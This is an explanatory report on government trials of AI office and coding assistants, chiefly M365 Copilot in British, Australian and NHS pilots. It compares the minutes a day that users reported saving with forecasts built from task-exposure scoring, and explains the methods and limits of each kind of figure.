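# Do government AI pilots save the time that was forecast?

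## Time-saving forecasts and assistant trials

AI assistants for office work draft text, summarise documents and meetings, and search an organisation's files. Governments have been trying them with public employees since about 2024, mainly to learn how much working time they save. Much of the interest came from forecasts, which in this literature are estimates of time saved that researchers make by scoring the tasks people do, without observing anyone use the tool. A trial, which governments also call a pilot or an experiment, is a limited release of an assistant to public employees, followed by an evaluation.

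In Britain, forecasts and trials have produced very different numbers. The Tony Blair Institute estimated in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial with 20,000 staff in late 2024, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. The figures differ partly because the forecast assumed that public bodies would use AI to the full and counted sensors and robots as well as software, while the trial covered one office product for three months.

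Governments already act on such figures. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the health service was extending the assistant to half a million people after a 30,000-person trial whose participants reported saving 43 minutes a day. Whether such figures are reliable enough to support these decisions depends on how researchers obtained them, so the following sections cover forecasts, then user surveys, then experiments.

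### What the assistant does

Most of the large trials tested M365 Copilot, Microsoft's paid AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint. It uses a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to write replies to instructions, or prompts. An official might ask it to turn the transcript of a Teams call into minutes, or to shorten a long report to one page. Before the model answers, the software searches the emails and documents the official has permission to open and passes relevant passages to the model with the prompt. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the assistant answer questions about an organisation's own work, and it makes the quality of the answers depend on how well the organisation keeps its files. According to the Government Digital Service, most bodies in the British trial kept the assistant's internet access off,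 so it drew only on internal material.

For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept diaries of how they used the tool, mostly during one week of November 2024. The most common of the 1,424 uses they logged were transcribing or summarising a meeting (16%), writing an email (12%), and summarising emails and other messages (11%). Someone still has to check and correct the assistant's output, which reduces any time saved.

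### How an ordinary trial runs

A public body buys licences, each giving one member of staff access to the assistant. Staff use it in their normal jobs for a few months, with some training, and answer a survey towards the end. In the cross-government trial, twelve organisations took at least 1,000 licences each and ran them from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service collected usage data from Microsoft's dashboard, held five focus groups, and received 7,115 survey answers. The survey asked people to estimate the time Copilot saved them each day by choosing from a set of bands. These estimates are self-reported savings, meaning the time users say the assistant saved, given from memory or in a diary.

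Other trials had much the same design. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, on Australia's 2024 trial of Copilot, drew on surveys, consultations and documents from more than 2,000 participants in over 50 agencies. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) covers a similar British trial of tools for programmers, with 2,500 licences between November 2024 and February 2025.

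The dashboard supplies the adoption rate, the share of licence holders who used the assistant at least once in a stated period. The rate depends heavily on the period chosen. The Government Digital Service counted anyone active in the previous 30 days and got a rate of about 80%. The Department for Business and Trade, with 1,000 licences for the same product in the same months, found 64% active in an average week and 30% on an average working day. A reader who sees only the 80% could easily mistake it for daily use.

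Dates also need care, because evaluations often appear long after the trial. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out on 28 September 2026, but staff tested Redbox, the department's in-house assistant, between December 2024 and March 2025. Microsoft also kept changing its product during the cross-government trial. It introduced agents, assistants that a department can tailor to its own documents, but the evaluators left them out of the analysis. One of the few surveys of current tools comes from Japan, where the Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the government's own AI platform. The agency estimated that Gennai saved about 1.83 hours a week per person, according to the Japanese news report *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

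### Tasks, savings and comparisons

Forecasters break a job into tasks, which are pieces of work with a recognisable beginning and end, such as writing up the minutes of a meeting.

Task exposure is a score for how far current AI could do a task or speed it up. The best-known scoring rule comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of how language models might affect the labour market. It counts a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. A task that takes an official an hour, such as writing minutes, is exposed if she could do it equally well in half an hour or less with the model's help. The score doesn't measure whether she has the tool, whether her manager lets her use it, or whether she trusts it with a particular meeting, and the researchers guessed that real reductions would fall short of their estimates. Either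 people or a language model can do the scoring. The Tony Blair Institute relied largely on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which 404 Media ridiculed in *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*.

The time an assistant saves is the time a task would have taken without it minus the time it took with it, including checking. If a briefing note takes 60 minutes with Copilot and would have taken 90 without, the saving is 30 minutes. The Department for Business and Trade asked its diarists for both times on every use. Unlike most evaluators, it also counted all the time spent on novel tasks as a loss. These were tasks people did only because the assistant was available, such as making a picture for a slide they would otherwise have left plain. The department also counted all the time spent as a loss when the user threw the output away.

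The 90 minutes in the briefing example is a counterfactual, the time the note would have taken without Copilot. Nobody can observe it because the official wrote the note only once, with Copilot, so she has to guess. Her guess may be good for a note she writes every week and poor for one she has never written before.

Researchers can replace the guess with a comparison group of similar staff without the assistant, whose answers or results are used to estimate what would have happened without it. To estimate Copilot's effect on time spent on email, for example, an evaluator asks staff with and without licences how long email takes and compares their answers. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), compared answers from 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 colleagues without licences in February and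 March 2025. The ministry chose whom to invite into the second group so that their grades and business areas matched the first. This ministry and the business department also took part in the cross-government trial, so the three evaluations overlap and their findings are not independent.

Matching two groups on grade does not make them equally enthusiastic. Self-selection is the distortion that arises when keen staff are more likely to join a trial or answer its survey. An analyst who already uses a chatbot at home applies for a licence while a colleague who dislikes the idea does not, so their later answers differ for reasons that have little to do with Copilot. Self-selection can occur at both stages. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers held about 70% of the licences, with the rest given out at random, but wrote 82% of the diaries that the department's analysts used.

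### Converting minutes into shares of a day

Forecasters usually give percentages and trial users report minutes, so comparing them requires a common unit. Full-time staff at HMRC, the UK tax authority, work 37 hours a week excluding breaks. The Scottish Parliament's *Hours of work policy* treats one day of a 37-hour week as 7 hours and 24 minutes, or 444 minutes. On that basis, the reported saving of 26 minutes is 5.9% of the day, and the forecast saving of a fifth of the day is 89 minutes, about 3.4 times as much.

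| Figure | Minutes a day | Share of a 444-minute day | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennai users, Japan, August–September 2026 (日本時事新聞) | 22 | 5% | 1.8 |
| M365 Copilot users, UK government, late 2024 (Government Digital Service) | 26 | 6% | 2.2 |
| M365 Copilot users, NHS trial before the 2026 rollout (Constantin) | 43 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Forecast for the UK public sector, 2024 (Tony Blair Institute) | 89 | 20% | 7.4 |

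The conversion treats everyone as a full-time British civil servant, so the Japanese and NHS percentages are approximate. Saving 26 minutes on each of about 222 working days comes to 13 days a year, the figure that the Government Digital Service gave.

Some public employees had also expected AI to save a fifth of their week before any large trial reported results. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector*, surveyed 938 people in British public services in November 2023. Respondents from the NHS estimated that they spent almost 50% of their time on bureaucracy and thought that good use of AI could bring this below 30%, saving a day a week. The saving was a prediction, and most of them did not yet use generative AI at work.

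### Four quantities

Much of the confusion in public debate comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. An official might write ten emails a day at six minutes each, and spend 40 minutes every other day writing up a meeting. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any job.

**Time on tasks AI could help with.** This official spends 80 minutes, or 18% of her day, on such tasks: 60 minutes on email and an average of 20 on meeting notes. None of that time has been saved yet. *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) describes an estimate of this type by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, with government partners. They estimated that activities AI could support take up 41% of working time, or about three hours of a 444-minute day. Treating this share as time saved would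 overstate the benefit several times over.

**Time saved on a task.** If the assistant halves both jobs, it saves three minutes on an email and 20 on a set of notes. Per-task savings look large because they refer to occasions when someone used the tool on work that suited it. Users in the cross-government trial reported that Copilot saved them 24 minutes on drafting documents and 26 minutes over the whole day, so the per-task figures cannot simply be added up. The Department for Work and Pensions' headline figure of 19 minutes a day is also a per-task figure, although it sounds like a total for each worker. It averages eight separate estimates, from 9 minutes for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. The eight add up to 155 minutes, over a third of the working day, yet only 30% of the users who answered said that Copilot saved them more than an hour.

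**Time saved per worker.** This depends on how often each task comes up and how often the person turns to the assistant for it:

S = Σ (nᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ) − N

Here S is the net saving in a day, nᵢ is how many times a day the worker does task i, aᵢ is the share of those times when she uses the assistant, sᵢ is the minutes saved each time after checking, and N is the minutes she spends on novel tasks. If the official used Copilot at every opportunity, she would save 30 minutes on email and 10 on meeting notes, or 40 in all. But she uses it for only half her emails and all her notes, which reduces the saving to 25 minutes, and she spends five minutes a day on a novel task, making pictures for slides. Her net saving is therefore 20 minutes, or 4.5% of her day. Exposed work takes up 18% of her day and the tool can halve it, but her net saving is only a quarter of the time that work takes.

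**Extra output.** The last quantity is the additional or better work that saved time makes possible, such as more letters answered or a more careful briefing. There may be none. Of the users at the Department for Work and Pensions who reported how they used their saved time, 89% said they put it into other work tasks, but this is little evidence of how much more they got done. The Government Digital Service could not establish how its users spent theirs. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that savings had raised productivity, though it had not made this a key aim and had collected little data on it. Some of its interviewees had used the time for training or a lunchtime walk. A cashable saving, which lowers spending, also requires a manager to decide, for instance, to pay for less overtime.

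## How the forecasts score tasks

To forecast how much of an official's work AI could help with, a researcher first lists the tasks in her job. The list may come from a database of occupations, from job adverts or from diaries that workers have kept. A person or a language model then gives each task an exposure score. The researcher multiplies each score by the share of working time the task takes, and adds up the results:

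E = Σ (wᵢ × eᵢ)

Here E is the exposure of the whole job, wᵢ is the share of her time that task i takes, and eᵢ is the task's score, from 0 if AI is no help to 1 if the task is fully exposed. The shares add up to 1. For a whole workforce, the researcher averages E over all the jobs, weighting each by the number of people who hold it.

The formula has no term for how often the official would use the assistant, so the researcher in effect assumes that the official would always use it.

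### The 50% rule

Most such forecasts follow *GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 study behind the 50% rule. Three of its four researchers worked at OpenAI. The study sorted 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into three classes. A task was E1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it took, with results good enough that the recipient would not notice or care about the model's help. It was E2 if the chatbot alone could not do this but software built on top of it could. All other tasks were E0, meaning no exposure.

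The total depends heavily on how E2 tasks are counted. About 15% of all tasks were exposed when only E1 tasks were counted. Adding the E2 tasks raised the figure to 47% when people did the labelling and 56% when GPT-4 did. The researchers' main measure counted each E2 task as half, because building the extra software takes investment, and gave 31% with human labels and 35% with GPT-4's.

They called the 50% line "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because annotators could apply it easily. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) instead counted a task if a language model would save at least 25% of the time compared with existing tools. It also took its weights from British surveys in which workers rated how important each task was to their own job.

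The annotators who made the 2023 labels had the GPT-3.5 family of models in mind. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique published in June, the scores measure what a language model of early 2023 could technically do with tasks from American occupations, and others who reuse the numbers often leave out the limits that the original researchers stated. Employment analysts were still using the 2023 scores in 2026, as *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) noted in November.

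### One job scored several ways

A hypothetical grants officer at a local council shows how much the rules matter. She works a 444-minute day, and the scorers have estimated how much AI could shorten each of her tasks.

| Task | Minutes a day | Possible cut in time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to applicants | 100 | 50%, with a chatbot alone | E1 |
| Checking applications for missing documents | 120 | 60%, with software linked to the case files | E2 |
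| Summarising applications for the panel | 60 | 30%, with a chatbot alone | E0 |
| Meetings | 90 | 10%, with a chatbot alone | E0 |
| Visiting projects | 44 | None | E0 |
| Deciding difficult cases | 30 | None | E0 |

Her exposure ranges from 17% to 63%, depending on the rule and on whether the researcher counts tasks or weights them by time.

| Rule | Share of her tasks | Share of her time |
|---|---|---|
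| A chatbot alone halves the time | 17% | 23% |
| The same, with half a point for E2 tasks | 25% | 36% |
| A chatbot or extra software halves the time | 33% | 50% |
| A chatbot or extra software saves at least a quarter | 50% | 63% |

If the estimates in the first table are right and she uses the tools every time, she saves 149 minutes, or 34% of her day. The percentages above don't measure time saved. The rule that gives 50% leaves out the smaller savings on summaries and meetings, but it counts all 220 minutes of her writing and checking, although the tools would save only 122 of them.

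A threshold also means that a modest change in one task's score can change the total sharply. If a second scorer thinks that software would cut the time for document checks by 45% instead of 60%, the task falls below the threshold, and the worker's exposure under the third rule drops from 50% to 23%. The estimated saving falls only from 149 minutes to 131.

Some forecasters apply another threshold to the whole job, and count it as automatable once exposed tasks take up enough of the worker's time. Given the same task scores, the grants officer's entire post would count as automatable if the threshold were 45% of her time, but she would keep her job and gain some free hours if it were 80%.

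### Where the tasks and hours come from

The Tony Blair Institute used O*NET for its July 2024 forecast, although the database covers American jobs. It described the procedure more fully that November in *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), which applied the same method to the private sector. GPT-4 estimated how much time AI could save on each of nearly 20,000 tasks and what kind of tool would be needed, from free chatbots to robots. Because the model gave an amount of time, the institute did not need a 50% line. It weighted the tasks by their share of working time and used the Labour Force Survey, Britain's main employment survey, to count how many people do each job. The July forecast was that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of the sector's working time.

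The Alan Turing Institute started with diaries that British public employees kept of their working days. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) collected them in a pilot time-use survey in February 2024. It asked each participant to pick two working days and record their main activity for every ten minutes, along with anything they did at the same time. Of the 4,774 people it approached, 1,915 responded, and they submitted 3,005 usable diaries. People who recorded records management as a main activity spent an average of 2 hours 42 minutes a day on it. This category includes filing, form-filling and writing up medical notes. The sample included some volunteers recruited through their employers. ONS weighted the answers by age, sex, region, sector and pay, but not by working pattern, so it warned against adding up the daily averages into weekly or yearly totals.

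*Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, June 2025) compared the activities in these diaries with what generative AI could do. According to a summary by the Catalan public agency AOC, it then added up the time spent on the activities AI could support. It estimated that these take up 41% of working time overall, 49% in education and 33% in healthcare. Frontline staff spent 38% of their time on such activities and other staff 46%.

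The research firm Public First also used time-use data in a forecast commissioned by Google Cloud, which sells AI services. Its report, *AI and the Public Sector*, drew on a survey of 415 public-sector workers. According to Google's *AI could be the key*, AI could automate up to a third of daily public-sector tasks.

In March 2024, Straub, Hashem and colleagues scored services instead of jobs in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, also from the Turing Institute. They found 377 services that central government offers online, with about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of those were checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. They then picked out the 201 services in which officials have to make a decision, such as issuing an urgent passport. These handle 143 million transactions.

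For each of the 201 services, a member of the team went through the web pages as an applicant would and worked out what officials must do behind the scenes, choosing from a standard list of 193 tasks. The score was the share of those tasks that labour economists class as routine, meaning repetitive and governed by rules. A service counted as highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. The 149 services that met this threshold handled 84% of the 143 million transactions. A 50% threshold would have included 200 services, and a 100% threshold only 66.

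Economists devised the idea of routine work to study earlier kinds of computing, so a high score may mean that ordinary software could do the work, or already does. Straub and colleagues acknowledged that they had no measure of how much government had already automated. They separately graded generative AI's potential in 20 of the less routine services, and rated it medium in 14 and high in one.

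The most detailed British forecast covers the civil service and is partly the work of government analysts. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) objected to standard task lists because these treat everyone with the same job title alike. They used economists as an example. The same model gave an average score of 0.65 to the tasks that O*NET lists for an economist, and 0.74 to those in the International Standard Classification of Occupations. Researchers often treat a job as automatable above 0.70, so economists would count as automatable only on the second list.

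The first version of the study, from December 2025, used job adverts instead. Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, read 193,497 civil service adverts, extracted 1.54 million tasks and scored each one from 0 to 1. Adverts do not state how many hours each task takes, so the researchers assumed that employers list the biggest tasks first, and gave each task three-quarters of the weight of the one above it. In an advert for a visa caseworker, processing applications and printing documents, at the top, scored 0.8 and 0.9, while staff engagement, at the bottom, scored 0.2. The job scored 0.53 with equal weights and 0.64 with declining weights. The researchers' overall estimates changed little when they weighted all tasks equally. They acknowledged that adverts are partly promotional and tend to leave out dull administrative work, which could make their estimates too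 low.

The researchers labelled about 18% of the adverts "Automation" because most of their tasks scored high, and thought that AI could feasibly take over many of these jobs entirely. They also ran a stricter test for full automation, which required tasks scoring at least 0.7 to fill 80% of the job's time. About 4% of the adverts passed, or 6.7% of civil servants after the researchers adjusted the sample to match the workforce.

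For another 76% of civil servants, they assumed that AI would take over only the tasks scoring 0.7 or more. This would free 5.2 million hours a week, about 13 hours for each person affected. Including tasks scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 would raise the total to 9.6 million hours.

### People and models as scorers

The Tony Blair Institute's use of GPT-4 drew the sharpest criticism. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told 404 Media in July 2024 that the researchers "might as well be shaking at Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives random answers to questions. She said that asking the model the question in two different ways could not make the result reliable, because the output was still synthetic text and not evidence.

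The institute replied that it had not simply asked ChatGPT for the answer, as PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) reported. It said it had written a set of rules, revised them on about 200 test tasks until the results matched expert assessments and published experiments, and then applied them to the whole database. Its paper described the model as a kind of "wisdom of the crowd" because the training text reflects what many people know.

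The comparison with a random toy goes too far. Ledingham and colleagues had four AI experts (an academic and three civil service data scientists) score 100 of their tasks, and the model's ranking of the tasks agreed moderately well with the experts' (an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the model tended to give higher scores. In *GPTs are GPTs*, GPT-4 also labelled more tasks as exposed than people did on the broadest measure (56% against 47%), though the two were almost level on the narrowest, at 14% and 15%. These results give some support to the suspicion that models overrate AI, mostly where the scorer has to imagine software that nobody has built yet.

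Human scorers are not a firm standard either. Ledingham and colleagues called the agreement among the four experts poor, and argued that a model would at least be more consistent. That may be true, but a consistent scorer can still be wrong. In 2023 the human annotators had reviewed OpenAI's models, but most had never done the jobs they were scoring. They and GPT-4 gave the same answer on direct exposure for 81% of tasks. However, each side marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed, and two scorers marking that share at random would agree about 75% of the time.

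Which model scores the tasks can matter more than whether a model or a person does. Ledingham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, who gave three leading models the exact rules from *GPTs are GPTs*. One model's average exposure score was 3.6 times as high as another's. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) used three models to score how readily AI could learn tasks. For the tasks that passed an initial screen, GLM-5.3 gave an average score of 59.6, while the other two gave 52.0 and 52.1. The broad relationship between these scores and other exposure measures held whichever model did the scoring.

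For the August 2026 version of their study, Ledingham and colleagues switched to averaging the scores of eight models. They also tested which parts of the scoring instructions changed the answers, and extended the data to 283,484 adverts and 2.7 million tasks. Average exposure was about 0.36, compared with 0.53 in the first version. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one weights jobs by salary and adjusts the sample to match the workforce. Still, the more careful scoring did not give a higher average, even though AI had improved in the meantime.

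Other researchers have updated the method in 2026 in different ways:

- *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the classes of the 2023 study but redefines them for agents, systems that carry out several steps with software tools on their own. The scoring model also receives documents about what AI can do, so that it relies less on its general impressions.
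- For *Who Counts as Exposed*, seven models with openly available weights scored 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, also with agents in mind. The researchers then adjusted the scores to fit the tasks that people bring to Anthropic's assistant, Claude.
- Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) started from use. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure measures, they matched work-related requests to Claude from August and November 2025 with 17,998 O*NET tasks.

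Counting real requests removes some of the guesswork, but it misses people who do the same task with another company's product or a tool inside their employer's own systems. This is a serious gap for government, where most of the large trials tested Microsoft's assistant.

International bodies use the same approach. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, scores tasks from 0 to 1, and Ledingham and colleagues note that it sets the scores using surveys of workers and panels of experts rather than a model alone. The International Monetary Fund's widely quoted estimate, cited by the Tony Blair Institute in November 2024, is that generative AI will affect about 40% of jobs worldwide in some way. This is a share of jobs, so it cannot be compared with a forecast of hours saved.

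### Checks against real work

The Tony Blair Institute compared its forecast with an experiment in which consultants carried out set tasks with AI. For two occupations with similar work, its method predicted savings of 24.7% (management analysts) and 19.5% (project management specialists), which the institute called "very close" to the experiment's results.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. An experiment of this kind measures time on a few chosen tasks, while the forecast covers an analyst's whole week. If AI helps less with the other tasks, the percentage saved over the whole job should be clearly smaller. The institute had also tuned its rules to match published experiments, so matching another one was a fairly easy test. Consultants' work is also very different from most public sector work, and the forecast covered nurses, teachers and police officers too.

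Each of the two Turing Institute forecasts has one input based on real activity. Onslow and colleagues took their hours from diaries. Straub and colleagues had official counts for about 866 million of their 965 million transactions and estimated the rest from visits to web pages. Neither source measures how the time changes when officials use AI. Straub and colleagues did desk research without involving the departments that run the services, and wrote that they could not be sure they had matched tasks to services correctly.

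In 2026 Ledingham and colleagues checked exposure scores another way, by testing whether the government had advertised fewer posts in more exposed kinds of work. They scored 949 combinations of department, profession and grade using adverts from before ChatGPT's release. In the second year after the release, a combination with exposure one standard deviation above the average had about 10% fewer postings. This suggests that the scores reflect a real feature of the jobs. It cannot show that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not observe who was using AI, and it does not measure time saved.

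*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (February 2026) makes the most direct comparison with time, using each occupation's exposure and the reduction in working time that users of generative AI reported. Workers in more exposed occupations reported larger savings, so the scores were useful for ranking jobs, but the savings were much smaller than forecast. Users in professional occupations reported working about 2.8% less and those in administrative occupations about 1.9% less. The Tony Blair Institute's November 2024 forecast, which assumed full adoption, was more than 25% for professional occupations and 46% for administrative ones. The forecast therefore also had these two large groups in the wrong order.

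Timing people as they do the tasks is one way to replace judgement with measurement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has designed a randomised trial to do this, in which people carry out simulated versions of O*NET work activities that need no specialist knowledge.

### What each figure measures

The headline percentages are shares of different things, so nobody can rank the forecasts by size or average them.

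| Forecast | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Straub and colleagues, March 2024 | 84% | Complex transactions in services whose tasks are mostly routine |
| Tony Blair Institute, July 2024 | 20% | Public-sector working time that AI could save |
| Onslow and colleagues, June 2025 | 41% | Public-sector working time spent on activities AI could support |
| Ledingham and colleagues, December 2025 | 18% | Civil service adverts in the most exposed group |
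| Ledingham and colleagues, August 2026 | 36% | Civil service pay, with each job counted in proportion to its exposure |

Only the Tony Blair Institute's figure is a forecast of time saved, and it is conditional on the public sector using AI "to its fullest possible extent". The institute described an ambitious rollout, largely complete within two parliamentary terms, which could mean ten years. When it estimated how far the workforce could shrink, it left out 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions, assuming they would do less unpaid overtime instead. This lowered the saving to a sixth. Its figures are based on what AI could do in 2024. A separate scenario, in which AI keeps improving, adds a further saving of 1% of working time each year.

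Straub and colleagues wrote about technical feasibility. Their best-known figure, about 1,200 person-years of work saved annually, assumes that AI saves one minute on each highly automatable transaction. They used the minute as an illustration and had no evidence for it. Onslow and colleagues chose the word "supported" and cautioned against careless use of AI in decisions that affect people's liberty or wellbeing, even where the activity counts towards the 41%.

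Ledingham and colleagues distinguish most explicitly between exposure and time saved. They define exposure as the share of a task's content that current AI could perform, and say that law, procurement, data and managers' choices all affect how much of that potential is realised. In the 2026 version, they also had a language model redesign 10,000 civil service roles around AI. In the redesigned roles, administration fell only from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance work, much of it reviewing AI output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%.

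## Trials that asked users how much time they saved

Forecasters have to assume how often officials would use an AI assistant and how much it would help. A government that runs a trial can ask the officials instead, and most published evaluations rely on their answers. These trials have no comparison group, so every figure depends on users' guesses about how long their work would have taken without the assistant.

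The reported savings range from about 22 to 95 minutes a day. The trials differed in their tools, jobs, respondents and questions. Most of the results date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

### Minutes a day from answer bands

In the British trial of M365 Copilot in late 2024, users' survey answers gave an average saving of 26 minutes a day. There were 7,115 answers, equal to 36% of the 20,000 licences. The Government Digital Service thought time savings were too complex for people to estimate exactly, so it asked them to choose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour".

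The analysts then replaced each band with its middle value, so someone who chose 20 to 30 minutes, for instance, would count as saving 25. The top band, for savings of more than an hour, has no middle value, so they counted everyone in it as saving 60 minutes. This lowers the average. If a tenth of respondents had chosen that band and had really saved 90 minutes each, counting them as saving 60 would lower it by three minutes.

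Reported savings varied widely. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day. If the first group saved nothing, the rest saved an average of about 31 minutes a day.

Users reported saving the most time on drafting documents, at 24 minutes. They reported saving 19 minutes on creating presentations and 9 on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings, which they did much more often. Copilot adoption never rose above 24% in PowerPoint, compared with a peak of 71% in Teams, and the service thought that more training could save users more time in PowerPoint.

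Staff in eight of the 15 professions in the trial reported saving an average of at least 26 minutes, and those in the middle and upper-middle grades averaged more than 29. The professions least satisfied with Copilot also reported the smallest savings. Policy teams, for example, found that it handled nuance and sources with conflicting opinions poorly. People familiar with AI tools and confident in using them reported larger savings. The service took this as a reason to train staff, but people who already like AI may also be quicker to credit it with saving time.

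The survey mostly reached people who used Copilot. Only 2% of respondents said they had not used it, while Microsoft's dashboard showed about 20% of licence holders inactive over a 30-day period. Of respondents, 39% used it several times a day and another 43% used it at least several times a week. If the inactive 20% saved no time and all other licence holders saved as much as the users who answered, the average saving would be about 21 minutes per licence. If only respondents saved time, the average would be 9 minutes.

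The trial's conditions may have reduced the savings. Departments did not hand out some licences until the end of October, and Christmas disrupted the last month, so many users had well under three months to learn the tool. Some may also have hesitated to change how they worked because they knew they would lose access at the end.

Programmers reported much larger savings in the Government Digital Service's trial of coding assistants, held in the winter of 2024–25. The average was 56 minutes a day, or 13% of a 444-minute working day. Departments assigned about 1,900 of the 2,500 licences, and staff activated 1,273. Of those, 1,100 were for GitHub Copilot, a separate product from M365 Copilot, and 173 were for Google's Gemini Code Assist. The main analysis used 424 survey answers, about a third of the number of activated licences.

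Part of the gap between 56 and 26 minutes comes from the form of the question. Programmers could choose any multiple of ten minutes from 0 to 120, whereas the M365 Copilot survey would have counted a saving of two hours as 60 minutes. About 38% of the programmers reported saving more than an hour. Capping their answers at 60 minutes would have lowered their average to between 33 and 52 minutes. That is still more than office staff reported, perhaps because a coding assistant helps with a programmer's main task.

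Respondents said 24 of the 56 minutes saved came from writing code or analysis, 21 from reviewing it and 10 from learning. The service warned that savings on different tasks might overlap and that optimism could have inflated the answers. It also had usage logs for GitHub Copilot, though one month was missing. On an average day, 418 of the 1,100 people who had activated the tool used it, and users accepted 15.8% of the lines of code it suggested. Only 39% of survey respondents said they committed suggested code, meaning they added it to a project's permanent record.

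Programmers can save a lot of time even if they accept few suggestions. Two-thirds of respondents said they spent less time searching for information or examples, and a programmer can learn from a suggestion without keeping it. But fewer than four in ten people with an activated licence used the tool on an average day, so a saving of 56 minutes a day is unlikely to apply to all of them.

### Hours saved on particular tasks

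Australia ran its whole-of-government trial earlier, from January to June 2024, with an early version of M365 Copilot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports that 56 agencies shared about 5,765 licences. Evaluators surveyed participants three times and received 1,556 responses before the trial, 1,159 during it and 831 afterwards. The last figure equals 14% of the number of licences.

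In the final survey, the evaluators asked how much time respondents saved on each of several tasks, rather than over the whole day. Respondents chose from brackets (0, 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and so on), and the Digital Transformation Agency averaged the midpoints, much as the British analysts did. The largest savings were 1.1 hours on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts, 0.9 on meeting minutes and 0.8 on searching for information. Savings on slides, data analysis, coding and written communication such as email were between 0.5 and 0.6 hours.

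In its summary, the Digital Transformation Agency said both that people saved around an hour when they completed one of three tasks (summarising, drafting or searching) and that they saved around an hour a day on these tasks. The first version is safer because the agency's figures assume that staff do each task every day, which the agency acknowledged probably makes them an upper bound. The averages for nine tasks add up to 6.3 hours, or 85% of a 444-minute day, which nobody could plausibly save.

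Most participants did not use Copilot daily either. According to *Employee-related outcomes*, a chapter of the Digital Transformation Agency's full evaluation, 811 people answered a question about how often they used it. Of these, 32% used it every day, 46% a few times a week, 21% a few times a month and 1% not at all. An official who saves an hour on one of these tasks twice a week saves an average of 24 minutes a day, about 5% of her working time. The British result of 26 minutes and the Australian result of an hour may therefore be closer than they look.

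Some occasional users said they stopped after a poor first experience, and others said that checking and editing the output took longer than writing it themselves. Focus group participants said they often forgot about the assistant because Microsoft had not made it prominent in the applications they already used. Many participants could not use it in Outlook because it worked only in the newest desktop version or on the web, so some copied their emails into Word or Teams instead.

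A few respondents said that they lost time by using Copilot (7% for slides, 6% for data analysis and coding, and 3% for summarising). Many participants checked the output carefully for mistakes, and some read every document it produced in full. In a separate survey at the industry department, 60% of participants said they had to make moderate to significant edits.

The people who answered were not typical of Australia's public servants. The Digital Transformation Agency compared its final sample with the whole workforce. IT and digital staff, who reported the largest savings, made up 22% of respondents but 5% of the workforce. The two executive grades just below the senior leadership made up 54% of respondents and 30% of the workforce. Service delivery staff made up 4% of respondents and 26% of the workforce, so the results provide little evidence about people who answer phones or process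 claims.

The agency treated the trial's estimates as an upper bound on what users saved in a day in early 2024. Virginia Wong, who directed the project at Nous Group, the consultancy that helped with the evaluation, thought the reported efficiencies were probably "at the lower end of what is possible". She was talking about what might happen once governments build AI into their main workflows, so both statements could be true.

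### What staff expected and what they reported

In the Australian trial, 330 people answered both the first and the last survey, so the evaluators could compare their expectations with their experience. Their general opinion of Copilot improved slightly over the trial, and 77% were positive at the end. But they reported less benefit than they had expected in most specific areas. Agreement that Copilot would help them attend fewer meetings fell by 54%, and agreement that it would reduce time spent on email fell by 32%. Among the specific benefits, only their view of its effect on the quality of their work improved.

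In the survey during the trial, almost a third of respondents said that Copilot in Excel had not met their expectations, while most were positive about Word and Teams. The agency thought that marketing had raised expectations of large time savings. Even so, 86% of respondents to the final survey wanted to keep Copilot, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved.

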